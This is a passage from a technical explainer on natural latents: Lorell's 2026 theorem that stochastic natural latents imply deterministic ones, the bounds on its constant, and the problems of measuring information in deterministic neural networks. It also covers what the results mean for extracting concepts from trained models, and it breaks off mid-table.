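JS(U,V) = ½ D_KL(U||M) + ½ D_KL(V||M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V does, so the divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Lorell could therefore use the same kind of three-step argument for errors of any size, without shrinking them or approximating.

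Suppose we resample from X2. Let e2 be the original Jensen–Shannon error for the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, e1 the error for the other redundancy condition, and m the error for mediation. After resampling, the first error is zero, the second is at most (2√e2 + √e1)², and the mediation error is at most (2√e2 + √m)². Because (2a + b)² ≤ 5(a² + b²), each new error is at most 5 times the sum of the original three. If the original three are equal, the more precise bounds are again 9 times the original error.

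In the detector example, resampling reduces the nonzero redundancy error under this measure from 0.31s to 0.28s bits, however rare the event is. But a small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't guarantee a small KL error. The same resampled latent has a KL error of 10.3s bits when s is one in a trillion. Lorell's result therefore doesn't repair the original proof. The later steps also use KL divergence and entropy, and Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure.

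### Testing the conjecture on small cases

Gillen and Harwood next tried to prove the conjecture themselves. They began with latents that are available for any pair of observations: a constant, with a total error of I(X1;X2), and a copy of X1 or X2, with a total error of H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1). As Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, some deterministic latent therefore always has an error of at most

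min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

If every stochastic latent had a total error of at least 1/n of this minimum, the conjecture would follow with a factor of n.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) came close to proving such a bound for two fair bits. The best stochastic latent they found is a coin flip when the bits differ. When the bits agree, it usually equals their common value, but differs from it with probability u. The table gives the total errors, in bits, calculated for latents of this form.

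| Chance that the bits differ | Constant | Copy of one bit | Best stochastic latent found | Best deterministic total ÷ stochastic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.269 | 1.75 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
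| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks at 1.818, where the constant and the copy are equally good. When the bits differ at least a quarter of the time, the best stochastic latent found is a constant, so adding noise doesn't help.

Harwood and Gillen found u as a root of a degree-six polynomial and showed that no small change to the latent lowers its total error. They didn't rule out a better latent of a quite different form, so the proof is incomplete even for this case. Changing the bits' individual probabilities didn't seem to raise the ratio.

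They also searched distributions in which each observation has three possible values. An outer search varied the distribution, and an inner one looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. The largest reliable ratios were about 1.79. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the search should have reached at least 1.818. A three-valued observation can reproduce the two-bit case by almost never taking its third value. A later comment on *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports a ratio of at least 1.948.

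Harwood and Gillen couldn't turn these results into a general proof. One attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. By convexity, the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its components' errors, but a proof needs a lower bound on the mixture's errors. Inequalities in the other direction introduced a factor that grew without limit in some cases.

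A reader's counterexample then showed that constants and copies aren't enough in general. Let X1 and X2 each be a string of 2k random bits. The first k bits are the same in both strings, and the rest are independent. The shared prefix is a natural latent with no error. But I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits, so a constant or a copy of either string has an error of k bits. No lower bound of the kind Harwood and Gillen wanted can hold for such strings, and a general proof has to use deterministic latents that keep only part of an observation.

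## What does the 2026 theorem prove, and how tight is its constant?

In August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture. For any two observations X1 and X2 with finitely many values, there is a function f of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1;X2|f) + H(f|X1) + H(f|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors of f, and the bracket is the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, and later proofs have reduced C to below 7. The same C works for every distribution, however many values the observations can take.

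If Λ has no error, neither does f. If each of Λ's errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so no error of f exceeds 3Cε. With C = 7, this bound is 21ε, more than twice the 9ε that the failed proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to establish. But the bound holds for errors of any size, and it supports Wentworth and Lorell's decision to build their theory on deterministic latents alone.

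Earlier in the year, Harwood and Gillen had guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write the statement and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another researcher had tried much the same thing with Anthropic's Claude Fable and had given up after about three weeks, in which the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times.

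### What the computer checked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. Someone who trusts Lean can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. An AI-written file might define a term in an unexpected way or include an extra assumption that makes the problem easier. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, such code is important evidence, but only after it has been tested.

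The strongest test of Lorell's theorem came from a researcher who had already formalized the conjecture without AI. With a small amount of connecting code, Lorell's files prove that version too, so the result doesn't depend on an AI's wording of the theorem. The researcher also ran the proof through Comparator, a tool that is less likely than Lean's ordinary check to accept an invalid proof.

After Claude Fable lowered the constant to 698, another model, Claude Opus 5, rebuilt the project from a clean copy. It found no placeholders for missing steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also found that the new constant applied to an intermediate quantity, while the general theorem in the files still had 1771. Lean had correctly checked both statements, but someone who looked only at the number 698 could have thought it applied to the general theorem.

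Lorell published the original proof only as code. The 698 version uses the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. It also uses Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product in terms of averages of powers of its factors. The version with a constant below 7 comes with a blueprint, an outline in ordinary mathematics that links to the Lean code.

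### The two sums for the noisy bits

The two noisy bits have four possible pairs of values, which we can group in only 15 ways, so we can find the lowest total error of any deterministic summary exactly. A constant summary has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.531 bits.

For any other function f, we can treat the four pairs as the corners of a square, with an edge between two pairs that have the same X1 or the same X2. Given the bit they share, the two pairs on an edge have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If f differs between them, the edge adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy error, because each value of the shared bit occurs half the time. A function that isn't constant must change value on at least two of the four edges, since a full trip around the square ends at the starting value, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.469 bits. X1 reaches this minimum and has no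 mediation error, so 0.469 bits is the lowest total error a deterministic function can achieve.

A stochastic latent can achieve a lower total. Wyner's hidden bit has a total of 0.342 bits, so the deterministic total is 1.37 times as large. Harwood and Gillen's latent, which in this example differs from the bits' common value about 4.3% of the time, has an even lower total.

| Variable | Errors counted | Mediation | Sum of the two redundancy errors | Total |
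|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Deterministic | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X1 | Deterministic | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | Stochastic | 0 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Harwood and Gillen's latent | Stochastic | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.269 |

Their latent leaves a little dependence between the bits unexplained, but its redundancy errors are lower by more than twice that amount, so the ratio rises to 1.75.

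The theorem leaves this latent stochastic. Even when both bits are known, 0.329 bits of uncertainty about its value remain, so its deterministic total is 0.927 bits, nearly twice that of X1, the best replacement. X1 agrees with the latent only 91% of the time.

### Between 2 and 7

One pair of observations and one latent are enough to give a lower bound on C. The noisy bits show that C must be at least 1.75, and changing their error rate to 0.11 raises this bound to 1.82. Both bounds hold even if Harwood and Gillen's latent isn't the best possible, because a better one would only increase the ratio.

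Lorell's numerical tests repeatedly produced a ratio of about 1.838, and Lorell expected the true constant to be between 2 and 5. Others then found examples with ratios of 1.948 and 1.96, and finally one above 2, an explicit distribution built on 30 points around a circle. The proof for this last example uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds every rounding error, but it does not use Lean.

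The upper bound fell from 698 to 517, then to 96. Alexis Olson then combined several people's work in a single Lean proof of a constant below 7. Olson also has a Lean proof that a factor of 2 is enough when each observation has only two possible values.

The constant for two-valued observations is therefore between 1.82 and 2, and the general constant is between 2 and 7. Observations with more possible values allow a worse ratio. Harwood and Gillen did not find one when they searched three-valued cases, but their optimiser often got stuck, and the example whose ratio exceeds 2 is far larger than any case they searched.

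### Looking for the function

The theorem guarantees that a good f exists but doesn't show how to construct it. If the observations take finitely many values, we could try every grouping of the possible pairs, but the number of groupings grows very fast. Two three-valued observations have up to 21,147 groupings, and two four-valued observations have about 10 billion. Lorell lists a constructive proof among the next goals.

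*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* contains a simpler way to score the candidates. For a function f of the pair, the chain rule gives

mediation error = I(X1;X2) + H(f) − [I(f;X1) + I(f;X2)],

sum of redundancy errors = 2H(f) − [I(f;X1) + I(f;X2)].

Among functions with the same entropy, the one with the largest I(f;X1) + I(f;X2) therefore has the smallest mediation and redundancy errors. Higher entropy helps with mediation and hurts redundancy, so the entropy determines the balance between them.

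Adding the two lines gives a total of

I(X1;X2) + 3H(f) − 2[I(f;X1) + I(f;X2)].

For the noisy bits and f = X1, this is 0.531 + 3 − 2 × 1.531, or 0.469. The term I(X1;X2) is the same for every f, so we can find the best function by minimising

H(f) − (2/3)[I(f;X1) + I(f;X2)].

This is the DIB objective with the pair as the data and each observation as a target. The DIB algorithm extends easily to two targets, but it can still get stuck in local optima.

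Someone who already has a good stochastic latent Λ might use it as a guide. The same post suggests looking for a function whose entropy equals I(X1,X2;Λ), the information that Λ carries about the pair, and which has as much information about each observation as Λ does. Its mediation error would then equal Λ's. The post uses a decomposition of information into unique, shared and synergistic parts to show that each deterministic redundancy error would be below 2ε if the stochastic ones are below ε. The chain rule gives a stronger result, because H(f|X1) would be

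I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1),

which is exactly Λ's stochastic redundancy error.

A perfect match would reproduce all three errors, so C would be 1 if one always existed. For the noisy bits, there is none. Harwood and Gillen's latent carries 0.671 bits about the pair, but the nearest entropies that a function of the pair can have are 0.569 and 0.993 bits. The method may still be a useful heuristic when the observations have many values, because the possible entropies are then closer together.

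### Why the errors have to be added

The theorem allows f to have a larger mediation error than Λ in exchange for smaller redundancy errors, or the reverse. In a stronger version, f would mediate at least as well as Λ, and only the redundancy errors would grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version using the noisy bits.

Let the latent equal X1 with probability p and be blank otherwise, independently of X1 and X2. When the latent is blank, all the dependence between X1 and X2 remains, so the mediation error is (1 − p) × 0.531 bits. Once X2 is known, X1 gives more information about the latent only when the latent isn't blank, so one redundancy error is p × 0.469 bits. The other is zero, because X2 gives no more information about the latent once X1 is known.

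A function that mediates at least as well cannot be constant, because a constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is too high for any p above zero. Every other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, by the argument about the square. The redundancy errors therefore increase by a factor of 1/p, which grows without bound as p shrinks.

| Probability of revealing X1 | Mediation error of the latent | Redundancy error of the latent | Least redundancy error of an allowed function | Ratio | Total stochastic error of the latent |
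|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.469 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.469 | 10 | 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.469 | 100 | 0.530 |

The last column shows why this doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem. The latent's total error is p × 0.469 + (1 − p) × 0.531, a weighted average of the totals for X1 and a constant, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The same is true for any pair of observations, so revealing one of them at random never gives a lower total error than always revealing the better one.

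As with a cap on a summary's entropy, a deterministic latent must be one of two functions that a stochastic latent can mix. Here a limit just below 0.531 bits excludes the constant function, which would have been almost as good.

This counterexample fails if f may have slightly more mediation error than the latent. If it may have 0.01 bits more, a constant f qualifies whenever p is below about 0.019, and the ratio can't exceed 53. If it may have 10% more error than the latent, the ratio can't exceed 11. These limits apply only to latents that reveal the noisy bit X1 at random, so they don't prove a relaxed theorem for other latents.

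Another way to strengthen the result would be to multiply the mediation error on both sides by a weight w and prove the bound with a single constant for all w. We could then require good mediation without a larger constant. Lorell's theorem covers w = 1 and implies a bound for any other weight, but with C multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger. For the noisy bits, the ratio tends to 1.37 as w grows, because Wyner's hidden bit is then the best stochastic latent.

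### More than two observations

There is also a Lean proof for any finite number of observations, which is mostly the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its constant depends on how many observations there are. The mediation error becomes

ΣH(Xi|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ),

which is zero when all the observations are independent given the latent.

Redundancy can now mean that the latent can still be worked out after losing any one observation, or that it can be worked out from any single observation. The first version of the proof covered only the first, weaker requirement, as its author noticed after announcing the proof. The updated version covers both requirements and all those in between.

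In the earlier example with three observations, each pair shares a fair coin flip that the third lacks. A latent consisting of all three flips determines every observation, so the observations are independent given the latent. Any two observations also determine the latent, so it meets the weaker requirement with no error. But each observation alone is missing one flip, so under the stronger requirement the redundancy errors add up to 3 bits, the same as the total error of a constant latent.

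### A maximal redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to derive the theorem from a stronger conjecture, which they posed in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025). It concerns variables that satisfy stochastic redundancy but may not mediate. Call R redundant if I(R;X1|X2) and I(R;X2|X1) are both at most ε. The conjecture is that for any two observations there is a variable Ω that meets three conditions, with errors that are small multiples of ε:

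- Ω is itself redundant.
- Ω is approximately deterministic, so H(Ω|X1,X2) is small.
- For every redundant R, I(R;X1,X2|Ω) is small, so someone who knows Ω learns almost nothing more about R from the observations.

When ε is zero, the block label meets all three conditions exactly.

Such an Ω would turn any stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent. Using the chain rule twice gives

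I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(Λ;X1|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X2).

The first term on the right is small because Λ is redundant and Ω is maximal, the second is small because Λ mediates, and the third is small because Ω is redundant and nearly deterministic. So Ω mediates too. If every error in the assumptions is at most ε, the new mediation error is at most 4ε and each deterministic redundancy error is at most 2ε. The same Ω would work for every Λ, so this would also give a rough method for finding a replacement.

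One natural way to build Ω is to join all the redundant variables. This works in the exact case, because if each observation determines two variables, it also determines the pair. In the approximate case, the errors add up each time we join another variable.

A reader used this to propose a counterexample with n independent copies of the noisy bits, where X1 is the list of all the first bits and X2 is the list of all the second bits. The first bit of any single copy is a redundant variable with an error of 0.469 bits, and Ω has to account for all n of these independent variables. If it includes them all, its redundancy error is 0.469n bits, which exceeds any fixed multiple of 0.469 when n is large enough.

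With an error rate of 0.1, the example is too weak, because a constant Ω leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty about each first bit, little more than twice the allowed 0.469. If we make the copies more accurate, so that each second bit is wrong one time in a thousand, the first bit of a copy has a redundancy error of only 0.0114 bits. Even if we allow Ω ten times this error, it can leave at most 0.114 bits of uncertainty about each first bit.

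The reader acknowledged that they had not ruled out an Ω that keeps most of the shared information in each copy with hardly any redundancy error. For copies this accurate, the exact case rules this out. Since the copies are independent, Ω's redundancy error for the whole list is at least the sum of its errors for the separate copies. If the total must stay below a fixed limit as n grows, the error for at least one copy must approach zero. All four pairs of values are possible in each copy, so a variable with no redundancy error is independent of that copy. By continuity, a variable with almost no error carries almost no information about the copy, so it can't leave only 0.114 bits of uncertainty about the copy's first bit.

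The conjecture therefore fails if the allowed errors depend only on ε. No other constant factor works either, because we can make the copies accurate enough to compensate. Lorell's theorem still holds because a natural latent for the whole list must also account for the dependence in every copy, so the stochastic errors on the right side of the inequality grow with n as well.

The reader also suggested two repairs. One is to let Ω's error grow with the amount of shared information it contains. The other is to judge every redundant variable by the fraction of its entropy that is shared, instead of the number of bits that are not. By that standard, the list of all the first bits is as good as any one of them, since about 99% of the entropy is shared in either case. The reader suspected that the conjecture might also need a restriction to observations with a roughly hierarchical structure. Nobody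 has yet proved a version with any of these changes.

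## How is information measured in a deterministic neural network?

Lorell's theorem covers observations with finitely many values. Many of the earlier results compare summaries by I(X;T), the information they carry about the data. A layer of a neural network is also a summary. Its value T is the list of activations, the numbers its neurons output for an input X. In most networks T is a continuous function of X, and I(X;T) is then infinite or a constant, whatever the network has learned.

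The reason takes one line. A function of the data has no noise entropy, so

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T) − 0.

If T is continuous, H(T) is infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. If X comes from a dataset of N distinct, equally likely inputs and each produces a different value of T, then H(T) is log N.

Suppose a single neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where w is its weight, X has a standard normal distribution, and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. For any nonzero w, T determines X exactly, so I(X;T) is infinite whether w is 0.001 or 1000. For a dataset of 4096 distinct inputs, it is 12 bits in both cases. Other neurons merge some inputs. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs wX if this is positive and zero otherwise. If half of the 4096 inputs are negative, I(X;T) is 6.5 bits for every positive w.

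Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the inputs are continuous and the network uses tanh or one of several other common activation functions.

Measuring I(T;Y), the information about the target, doesn't avoid the problem. It is finite when Y is a class label, but a layer that gives every input in the dataset a different value keeps all of I(X;Y). According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), most networks do this for almost any weights, so an untrained layer usually has as high an I(T;Y) as a trained one.

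### Binning and the compression phase

One remedy is to divide each neuron's range into bins and calculate the entropy of the bin labels. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins per neuron. They trained small tanh networks to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4096 input patterns, and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the correct answer. Their measured information about the input then fell for most of the training.

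Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They also believed compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper) traced the fall to the combination of tanh and equal bins. Weights usually grow during training, and as they do, tanh pushes most activations close to −1 or 1, into the two end bins. The table shows this for the single neuron, along with the result of using equal bins for wX instead of T.

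| Weight w | Bits with 30 equal bins for T | Bits with equal bins for wX, each 3.3 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

As w grows from 1 to 100, the neuron appears to compress its input when measured with the first set of bins and to gain information when measured with the second, though the true mutual information is infinite throughout. When Saxe and colleagues used the second spacing for the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers.

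Their other experiments tested the proposed explanation. ReLU networks learned the same task without compression, except in the final layer, which was of a different type. Training on the whole dataset at once, which removes the randomness, produced the same compression in tanh networks as stochastic gradient descent did. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

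Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell while it was still learning the relevant ones, but its total information about the input didn't fall. A network can therefore discard irrelevant detail without a separate compression phase.

The bin label is a coarser version of the activations T, and both are deterministic functions of the input, so binning adds no randomness. Later layers still receive the exact activations, so the measured information can be higher in a later layer than in an earlier one. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for the true values.

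### Adding noise

Another remedy is to add random noise to T and measure how much information about the input survives. For a linear neuron T = wX with X as before, adding normal noise with standard deviation σ gives

I(X;T + noise) = ½ log(1 + w²/σ²).

With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 3.3 bits, and each tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 more. The result also depends on the units of the activation. If we divide w by 10 and multiply the next layer's weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the measured information falls to 0.5 bits. Saxe and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that networks that generalise identically can have very different measured information.

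If noise is added only in the calculation, the layer itself is still deterministic. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) instead adds noise to the network, during both training and use. The layer is then a stochastic summary with finite information about the input, and the data processing inequality holds again. Small amounts of noise did little harm to accuracy. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and 2200 with σ = 0.5.

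Goldfeld and colleagues explain compression with one tanh neuron whose output has added noise with σ = 0.01. The neuron receives four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and is trained to separate 3 from the others. When the weight w is 0, all four outputs coincide and carry no information about the input. As w grows during training, the outputs spread out until they can be distinguished despite the noise, and the information reaches 2 bits. Then tanh pushes the outputs for −3 and −1 too close together to distinguish, which reduces the information to 1.5 bits. Finally the output for 1 joins them, which reduces it to 0.81 bits. Without noise, the information would be 2 bits at every nonzero w.

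They found the same link in larger noisy networks, where measured information fell as inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. In the network from the original 2017 experiment, regularizing the weight matrices toward orthonormality prevented both the clustering and the compression, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. Binned entropy also tracked the clustering, including in networks without noise. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the activations, but not a loss of information about the input.

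Even this link depends on the amount of noise. If σ is large enough to make inputs of the same class nearly indistinguishable from the start, tightening their cluster barely changes the measured information, which then rises as the classes move apart.

### Training a stochastic encoder

Some researchers wanted to use the information bottleneck objective to train networks as well as to analyse them. Amjad and Geiger show that this objective is ill-posed for deterministic networks. With continuous inputs, it is infinite for almost all weights. With a finite dataset, it changes only when the representations of two inputs merge or separate, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimise it. The objective also gives the same score to a layer that puts two classes on opposite sides of a threshold and a layer that interleaves them, if an invertible function maps one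 layer's outputs to the other's. Amjad and Geiger attribute the reported successes of bottleneck training to changes that avoid these problems, such as making the network stochastic.

The variational bottleneck is the best-known such change. For each input, the network calculates a mean and a variance, draws T from the normal distribution they define, and passes only this draw to later layers. Training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and the average KL divergence of p(t|x) from a reference distribution q(t). This average equals

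I(X;T) + D_KL[p(t) || q(t)],

so it is an upper bound on I(X;T), and the bound is tight when q matches the overall distribution of T. For example, if X has a standard normal distribution, T is X plus noise with σ = 1, and q is also standard normal, the bound is 0.72 bits and the true value is 0.5.

Here the summary is stochastic, and the network learns how much noise to use. More noise lowers the KL term but makes the label harder to predict, so training leads to a positive amount of noise.

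Dropout can have a similar effect. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor close to 1. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) proves that this makes I(X;T) finite for a broad class of activation functions, extending an earlier result for ReLU networks. Users normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the layer deterministic again, but Adilova and colleagues left it on for their measurements.

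### The dispute since 2019

Later studies disagreed about whether compression occurs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression using estimators that adjust to the activations, although Geiger notes that its timing depended on the initial weights. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, lists further studies that found compression, some in ReLU networks.

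Geiger reviewed 20 studies, of which five found no compression and nine had mixed results. He concludes that the measured compression is often geometric, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation is more convincing than the evidence for one.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoids infinite information by studying layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1. But a layer of 20 such neurons still has about a million possible outputs. If nearly every one of N samples produces a different output, the estimated entropy is close to log N, whatever the true entropy is. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 samples are enough for only about ten neurons.

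They trained 375 such networks. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. This supports the 2017 account less than it may seem to, because in the runs they plot, the peak came in the first epoch (pass through the data), when the activations were still close to random. Compression also had no consistent relationship with accuracy. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one design to 0.86 for another. A layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

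Adilova and colleagues compared information with clustering in about 500 trained networks, including image and text models. Tighter clusters tended to go with more information about the input, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues found the opposite. The rank correlation was 0.83 on test data for networks that learn their own noise and 0.46 on training data for networks with dropout, but some training settings reversed its sign.

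The two findings are compatible. If the noise is fixed, tightening a cluster makes its members harder to tell apart. If the network can adjust its noise, it can also lose information by adding more, which spreads the clusters out. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, but they haven't tested this.

Some recent work still uses the two-phase account. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) builds on it in a study of language-model training, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teach it but warn that I(X;T) can be infinite or uninformative. The evidence now supports the narrower claim that measured information often falls during training, for reasons that depend on the network and the method of measurement.

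### Restricting the decoder

The remaining remedy leaves the activations unchanged and restricts which decoders can be used to read them. We choose a class of decoders, such as all linear ones, and measure how much better the best of them predicts the target with T than without it. Researchers call this V-information, where V is the class of decoders. It doesn't require adding noise to the layer or to the measurement.

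Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the target is whether they differ. The bits determine the target, but a linear decoder applied to them can do no better than chance. If a layer computes whether the bits differ, the same decoder can extract the full bit of information from that layer's output.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) apply a related measure to nine image-recognition networks. For each convolutional layer, they reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output and record the fraction of the variance they recover. In seven of the networks, a linear decoder recovered nearly all the variance from the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels, but only 10% to 40% from the last such layer.

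Larger, nonlinear decoders recovered more information than the linear one where the layer had a real bottleneck, so the linear figures are lower bounds. Comparisons between trained and random weights were less sensitive to the choice of decoder. In 18 of 20 cases, the linear decoder and the largest one gave the same result on whether trained weights preserved more information than random ones.

### What "little information loss" requires

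Suppose a layer has two neurons with independent, normally distributed activations. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01, and we summarise the layer by keeping only the first. The table shows the information lost when we add the same amount of noise to both neurons.

| Noise, σ | Bits in both neurons | Bits lost by dropping the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.34 | 0.007 |
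| 0.01 | 7.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

The loss is 0.2% of the total in the first row and 25% in the third. With a decoder scored on variance, the measured loss would be 0.01%. Yet if the next layer multiplies the second neuron, which the summary dropped, by 1000, the network's output depends mainly on that neuron.

Anyone who says that a summary of activations loses little information therefore has to specify a noise level, a bin width or a class of decoders. If they use decoders, they also need to specify the score, since variance and bits can rank the same losses differently. If they estimate information from samples, they need to report the number of samples, N, because an estimate close to log N may reflect only the size of the dataset.

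To help set the scale, we can add noise to a layer, find the largest amount that leaves the output almost unchanged, and ignore differences smaller than that. The error counts of Goldfeld and colleagues suggest a limit between 0.1 and 0.2 for their digit network, but they trained it with noise, and a network trained without noise may tolerate less. We also have to find the limit separately for each layer, and perhaps for each direction within a layer, because rescaling the weights changes the size of the activations without changing what the network computes.

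## What follows for extracting a model's concepts?

Extracting a concept from a trained model means finding a function that takes an input, or the activations it produces, and returns a value people can interpret, such as whether a passage is about cooking. Examples include a linear probe and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. In a deterministic network, both are deterministic summaries of the input, but so is every other function of the activations, including meaningless ones. So we can't expect a person or another model to use the same feature just because it is deterministic.

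The conditions for a deterministic natural latent are much stricter. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the redundancy condition with the colour of a bike in a picture, which any small patch of the bike reveals. If a person's concept is a deterministic natural latent and the model's latents mediate between the same observations, then the concept is approximately a function of those latents, by the earlier translation result.

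The guarantee is weaker for stochastic natural latents. It covers only a latent's information about the data, and according to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, it assumes the two agents' latents are related only through the data.

Both guarantees also assume that the person and the model assign the same probabilities to the observations. The theorems can fail when the two agree only approximately, as acknowledged in a reply in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that both observations contain a random 10,000-bit string. Alice thinks the two strings are always identical, and Bob thinks they are independent. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. The string is a latent with no error under Alice's probabilities, but under Bob's, someone who sees only the second observation has, on average, 10 bits of uncertainty about the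 string in the first.

A deterministic replacement can also be a different concept from the original. The comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* discuss an example in which the temperature determines whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at the same temperature, knowing either one gives as much information about the temperature as knowing both, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic latent is only whether the temperature is above that threshold. If the thresholds differ, temperature is no longer a good natural latent. With temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 20 degrees and thresholds of 8 and 12, temperature's stochastic errors total 1.10 bits, while a constant has an error of 0.42 bits.

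### Searching for triples

The same post proposes finding natural latents in data by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then computing the value that all three determine.

For variables A, B and C, the test is whether I(B;C|A), I(A;C|B) and I(A;B|C) are all small. These are exactly the three stochastic errors of A as a latent for B and C, so we don't have to invent a latent before testing for one. If they are small, Lorell's theorem implies that some function of B and C has small deterministic errors, so B and C each nearly determine its value. A nearly determines it too, because A mediates between B and C.

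Suppose three people label passages as being about cooking or not. Half the passages are about cooking, and each person is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Each of the three errors is 0.041 bits, for a total of 0.122 bits. One person's label is a good deterministic choice for the shared value, with a total error of 0.140 bits.

Two kinds of triple can pass the test without revealing a concept. Three independent variables pass with no error, but the only value they share is a constant. Three successive layers of a network also pass if every layer keeps all inputs distinct, because each layer then determines the other two, and the value they share is everything in the layer. A useful triple lies between these extremes, but the theorems don't specify which variables to choose. The variables could be parts of the input, groups of neurons, or features from different models.

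Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure on a trained network. The search would be large, since an autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 730 billion triples. For continuous activations, we would also have to choose a noise level or a class of decoders before measuring the errors.

### What the constant costs

Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. With Lorell's original constant of 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 17.7 bits. With a constant of 96, the limit is 0.96 bits. Even the lower limit is of little use for a yes-or-no concept whose answers are equally likely, because a summary that always takes the same value already has an error of about 1 bit.

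The current constant, just below 7, reduces the limit to 0.07 bits. Someone who sees either observation could then guess the latent's value with at most a 3.5% chance of error. A constant of 2 would reduce that maximum to 1%.

The table uses the same constants for the three labellers. A guarantee is useful only if it is lower than the error of a constant summary.

| Each person's error rate | Total stochastic error | Guarantee, C = 96 | Guarantee, C = 7 | Guarantee, C = 2 | Error of a constant | Error of one person's label |
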